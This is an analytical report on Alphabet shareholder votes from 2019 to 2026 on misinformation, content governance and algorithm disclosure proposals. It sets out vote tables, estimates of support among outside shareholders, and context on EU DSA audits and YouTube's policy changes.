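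Outside firms conduct the audits, but the platforms hire them. EY's *2024 Google Ireland Limited DSA Audit Report* (2024) was the first for YouTube, and EY also audited Alphabet's accounts in the years of the shareholder proposals. The choice of auditor can matter. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X replaced its first auditor, FTI Consulting, after the firm was relatively critical of X's management of systemic risks, while other platforms kept their auditors.

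KPMG (2026) found that the share of positive audit opinions rose from 72% in the first year to 79% in the second, while negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%. These figures combine all the platforms, so YouTube's and Search's results cannot be identified from them. Audit opinions also concern compliance with legal duties, many of which a platform can meet without reducing misinformation.

Regulators have begun to demand evidence on amplification itself. In November 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok had not properly assessed how its recommendations could draw users into harmful sequences of videos. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, argues that the finding has implications for other platforms with similar feeds. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) has made a narrower complaint about YouTube, alleging that it makes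 it too hard for users to choose recommendations that don't rely on profiling. This complaint concerns users' choices more than the spread of false videos.

YouTube has since dropped some of the rules it enforced when the board wrote its 2022 replies. In June 2023 it stopped removing false claims that widespread fraud had changed the outcome of the 2020 US presidential election, saying that removals could restrict political speech without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence. It retired its remaining separate rules on Covid-19 misinformation in December 2024. The board had not named these rules in its replies on misinformation, but it had cited the Community Guidelines, which included them. In 2025 Alphabet told Congress that YouTube would give creators banned under the old rules a chance to return.

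Google also retreated from part of the EU disinformation code that the board had cited in 2022. In January 2025 it told the European Commission that it would not adopt the code's commitments on fact-checking. Google still reports under the code on Search, YouTube and advertising.

These changes make YouTube's figures harder to compare over time. Once YouTube permits a false claim, views of videos that repeat it no longer count towards the violative view rate, so the rate can fall even if people watch the same videos as before. Investors who favour free expression may still welcome the changes, and the board had never promised to keep any particular rule.

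## How shareholders voted, and what the votes show

Support for the twelve content proposals ranged from 0.4% to 23.1%. The vote counts below come from the Form 8-K that Alphabet filed with the SEC after each June meeting. For 2021 the table gives only percentages, from *Nomination of Human Rights and/or Civil Rights Expert to Board* and *Report on Takedown Requests at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, both by PRI, a UN-supported investor network that tracks shareholder proposals.

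| Year | Item | Subject | For | Against | Abstain | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 | Societal risk committee | 57,757,560 | 598,089,219 | 3,853,935 | 8.8% |
| 2019 | 14 | Google Search in China | 14,201,226 | 638,898,701 | 6,600,787 | 2.2% |
| 2019 | 16 | Content governance report | 44,886,156 | 602,726,228 | 12,088,320 | 6.9% |
| 2020 | 7 | Human rights risk committee | 102,370,946 | 527,163,729 | 2,196,655 | 16.3% |
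| 2020 | 10 | Takedown requests | 72,012,185 | 557,546,479 | 2,172,666 | 11.4% |
| 2020 | 13 | Human or civil rights expert on the board | 56,739,398 | 573,507,854 | 1,484,078 | 9.0% |
| 2021 | 5 | Human or civil rights expert on the board | – | – | – | 10.3% |
| 2021 | 7 | Takedown requests | – | – | – | 13.3% |
| 2022 | 12 | Government takedown requests | 2,422,967 | 597,589,694 | 3,767,288 | 0.4% |
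| 2022 | 15 | Algorithm disclosures | 117,998,457 | 483,701,300 | 2,080,192 | 19.6% |
| 2022 | 16 | Misinformation and disinformation | 138,860,290 | 462,429,154 | 2,490,505 | 23.1% |
| 2022 | 17 | External costs of disinformation | 21,171,063 | 578,562,198 | 4,046,688 | 3.5% |

The percentages follow the SEC's method, which divides the votes for a proposal by the total votes for and against it. Including abstentions in the total, as Alphabet does, makes little difference. The largest change is for the 2019 content governance report, where support falls from 6.9% to 6.8%. PRI's *Misinformation and Disinformation at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* gives 23.09% for the 2022 proposal, which matches the result of the SEC's method.

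### Estimating support among outside shareholders

Because the founders hold most of the votes, the overall percentages show little about what other shareholders wanted. Trillium's *Alphabet, Inc* (2022) reports that its algorithm proposal won 19% of the vote overall (19.6% before the decimal was dropped) and 56% among "outsiders". The 56% must be an estimate, since Alphabet does not publish results by share class.

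A common way to make such an estimate is to assume that every Class B vote went against the proposal, then remove those votes. Alphabet had 44,404,426 Class B shares in April 2022, each with ten votes. For the algorithm proposal, the calculation is:

- Class B votes: 44,404,426 × 10 = 444,044,260
- Remaining votes against: 483,701,300 − 444,044,260 = 39,657,040
- Estimated outside support: 117,998,457 ÷ (117,998,457 + 39,657,040) = 74.8%

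This is far above Trillium's 56%. Trillium appears to have removed only the votes of Alphabet's directors and executive officers, who together held 392,098,385 votes, including a small number from Class A shares. Without those, 91,602,915 votes against remain, and support is 56.3%. Removing only Page's and Brin's 380,608,560 votes gives 53.4%.

The three methods give these estimates for other proposals on the 2022 ballot, including the racial equity audit, a proposal for an independent study of Alphabet's effects on Black, Indigenous and other people of colour.

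| 2022 proposal | Founders' votes removed | Directors' and officers' votes removed | All Class B votes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 62.9% | 66.4% | 88.3% |
| Racial equity audit | 60.9% | 64.3% | 85.4% |
| Algorithm disclosures | 53.4% | 56.3% | 74.8% |
| External costs of disinformation | 9.7% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Government takedown requests | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.6% |

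The estimates in the first column are the most reliable because the vote totals show how the founders must have voted. Brin, who had the smaller holding, had about 186 million votes, more than were cast for the algorithm proposal (118 million) or were missing from the meeting (about 111 million). So unless the founders split their votes, both opposed it. The same reasoning applies to the other four proposals.

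The last column is much less reliable. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a financial data vendor, calls the assumption that all Class B votes followed the board "standard and conservative", but that assumption produces the highest estimates of outside support. It was also wrong for at least one proposal in 2022, on equal voting rights. Alphabet reported only 402.9 million votes against that proposal, so at least 41 million Class B votes cannot have opposed it.

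People who were neither directors nor executive officers held about 52 million Class B votes, including 31 million held by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Assuming the directors and officers all voted against the algorithm proposal, about 75% of the remaining Class A votes were in favour if the other Class B holders all opposed it, and about 42% if they all supported it. Trillium's claim of majority support therefore holds for all shareholders other than directors and officers, taken together, but may not hold for ordinary Class A shareholders.

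The evidence of majority support is stronger for the misinformation proposal. Under the same assumptions, between 55% and 88% of the remaining Class A votes were in favor.

None of these methods shows what shareholders who didn't vote would have preferred. Even if every vote for the algorithm proposal came from Class A shares, those votes would represent only 39% of that class. The figures also count votes rather than shareholders, so a few large institutions could decide whether a proposal won a majority of outside votes. BlackRock and Vanguard, two large fund managers, together held about 43 million Class A shares in 2022.

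### Which requests won support

The misinformation proposal received more votes than any other shareholder proposal in 2022 except the one on equal voting. It did slightly better than the proposal for a racial equity audit, which attracted more publicity. Open MIC's *Majority of Alphabet Independent Shareholders Vote To Support A Racial Equity Audit* (2022) reported that the audit proposal had 22.4% support overall and 64.3% among independent shareholders, a group that excludes directors and officers. Open MIC, a nonprofit, had worked with shareholders on that proposal. As You Sow's *Majority of Independent Shareholders Call on Alphabet to Address Growing Water Risks* (2022) reported 64% support among independent shareholders for another proposal on the same ballot.

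Several other proposals that year, on subjects such as climate risk and lobbying, won between 17% and 23% of the vote. Some shareholders were therefore willing to press Alphabet on social and environmental matters beyond misinformation, which makes it hard to attribute the rise in support since 2019 to YouTube's conduct alone.

Support nonetheless rose sharply. The 2019 proposal for a content governance report won 6.9% of the vote, or about 18% with the founders' votes removed. The 2022 misinformation proposal won 23.1%, or 63% without the founders. Over the same period, support for equal voting rose only from 30.1% to 33.2%. In 2022, unlike in 2019, investors asked for an independent human rights assessment, which may have appealed to shareholders who saw little use in another report by the company.

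Support in 2019 was lower than the 12.8% that Arjuna Capital's similar proposal had won in 2018. Alphabet had published more about enforcement in the meantime, which may have satisfied some investors. Others may have been undecided, since abstentions rose from 3.7 million to 12.1 million, the most for any proposal on the 2019 ballot.

Support for proposals to change the board varied. In 2020, Alphabet reported 102.4 million votes for creating a human rights committee and 56.7 million for adding a human or civil rights expert to the board. Some shareholders may have wanted closer oversight without restricting whom the board could nominate.

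John Chevedden's proposal on the external costs of disinformation received only about 10% support, even with directors' and officers' votes excluded. He had hoped to persuade diversified investors, of which large index funds are the clearest example. But most outside votes went to the human rights assessment on the same ballot and not to his proposal. Shareholders could evidently worry about disinformation without accepting his economic argument or wanting the report he proposed.

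The takedown proposals won 11.4% of the vote in 2020 and 13.3% in 2021. Support fell to 0.4% in 2022, when the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, filed a version about requests from the US government. That version changed both the proposal's request and the political argument for it.

Hostility to the filer probably isn't the whole explanation. In 2026 a different proposal from the Center, on how Alphabet oversees the data it uses for AI, won 12.2% of the vote, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. That was more than any other shareholder proposal that year except the one on equal voting.

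The takedown and rights expert proposals each went to a second vote in 2021 and fell short of the 15% needed for a third attempt, so Alphabet could have sought to exclude both from the 2022 ballot. The rights expert proposal did not return in 2022, and the takedown proposal came back only in the Center's version.

### Investors' stated reasons

Some investors publish explanations of their votes. AllianceBernstein (2022), a large fund manager, supported the racial equity audit and a report on climate lobbying. It reasoned that lobbying disclosure would help shareholders understand risks that could be material. Investors who wanted reports on misinformation made a similar argument, but AllianceBernstein's support for lobbying disclosure does not imply that it supported those reports too.

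AllianceBernstein also voted against John Hennessy, who chaired both the board and its governance committee, because Alphabet had not acted on shareholders' repeated requests for one vote per share. Shareholders cast 49.3 million votes against Hennessy, nearly five times as many as against either founder. Some investors were thus using director elections to object to the share structure.

Proxy advisers such as Institutional Shareholder Services, which had backed Arjuna's 2018 proposal, can also influence the result. Another adviser, Glass Lewis (2025), recommended voting against the director Larry Page because of his attendance. Votes against him rose from 2% in 2024 to 19% in 2025, then fell to 2% in 2026. The timing suggests that many outside investors respond to the same specific complaint, though it doesn't show how many were following Glass Lewis.

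The vote totals don't show why institutions voted against a content proposal. Some may have agreed with the board that Google already published enough, while others may have wanted more disclosure but found the request too vague, too costly or badly argued.

### After 2022

Trillium filed its algorithm proposal again in 2023 with the same request, so the two votes are easy to compare. Trillium's *Alphabet Inc* (2023) reports that support fell to 17%. Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) lists 2.18 billion votes for and 10.62 billion against. These counts are much larger than the earlier ones because Alphabet split each share into twenty in July 2022. Support for a lobbying report also fell, from 19.0% to 17.9%, so the decline was not limited to the algorithm proposal.

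A proposal for a report on how YouTube's policies aligned with legislation did slightly better in 2023, with 18.0%. Another proposal that year reused much of the wording of the 2019 content governance request, but its supporters alleged that Google was censoring disfavoured views. It won 0.6%, less than a tenth of the 2019 result. Since the wording was similar, shareholders were probably judging the argument and its supporters as much as the requested report.

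Misinformation returned to the ballot in 2024 in a proposal for a report on the risks of generative AI. The proposal won 17.6% support, based on the votes Alphabet reported. The results Alphabet filed in June 2025 include no proposal on the subject. In June 2026, a proposal for a report on AI-generated misinformation won 9.3%. With all Class B votes removed, support was about 29%, compared with 88% for the 2022 misinformation proposal.
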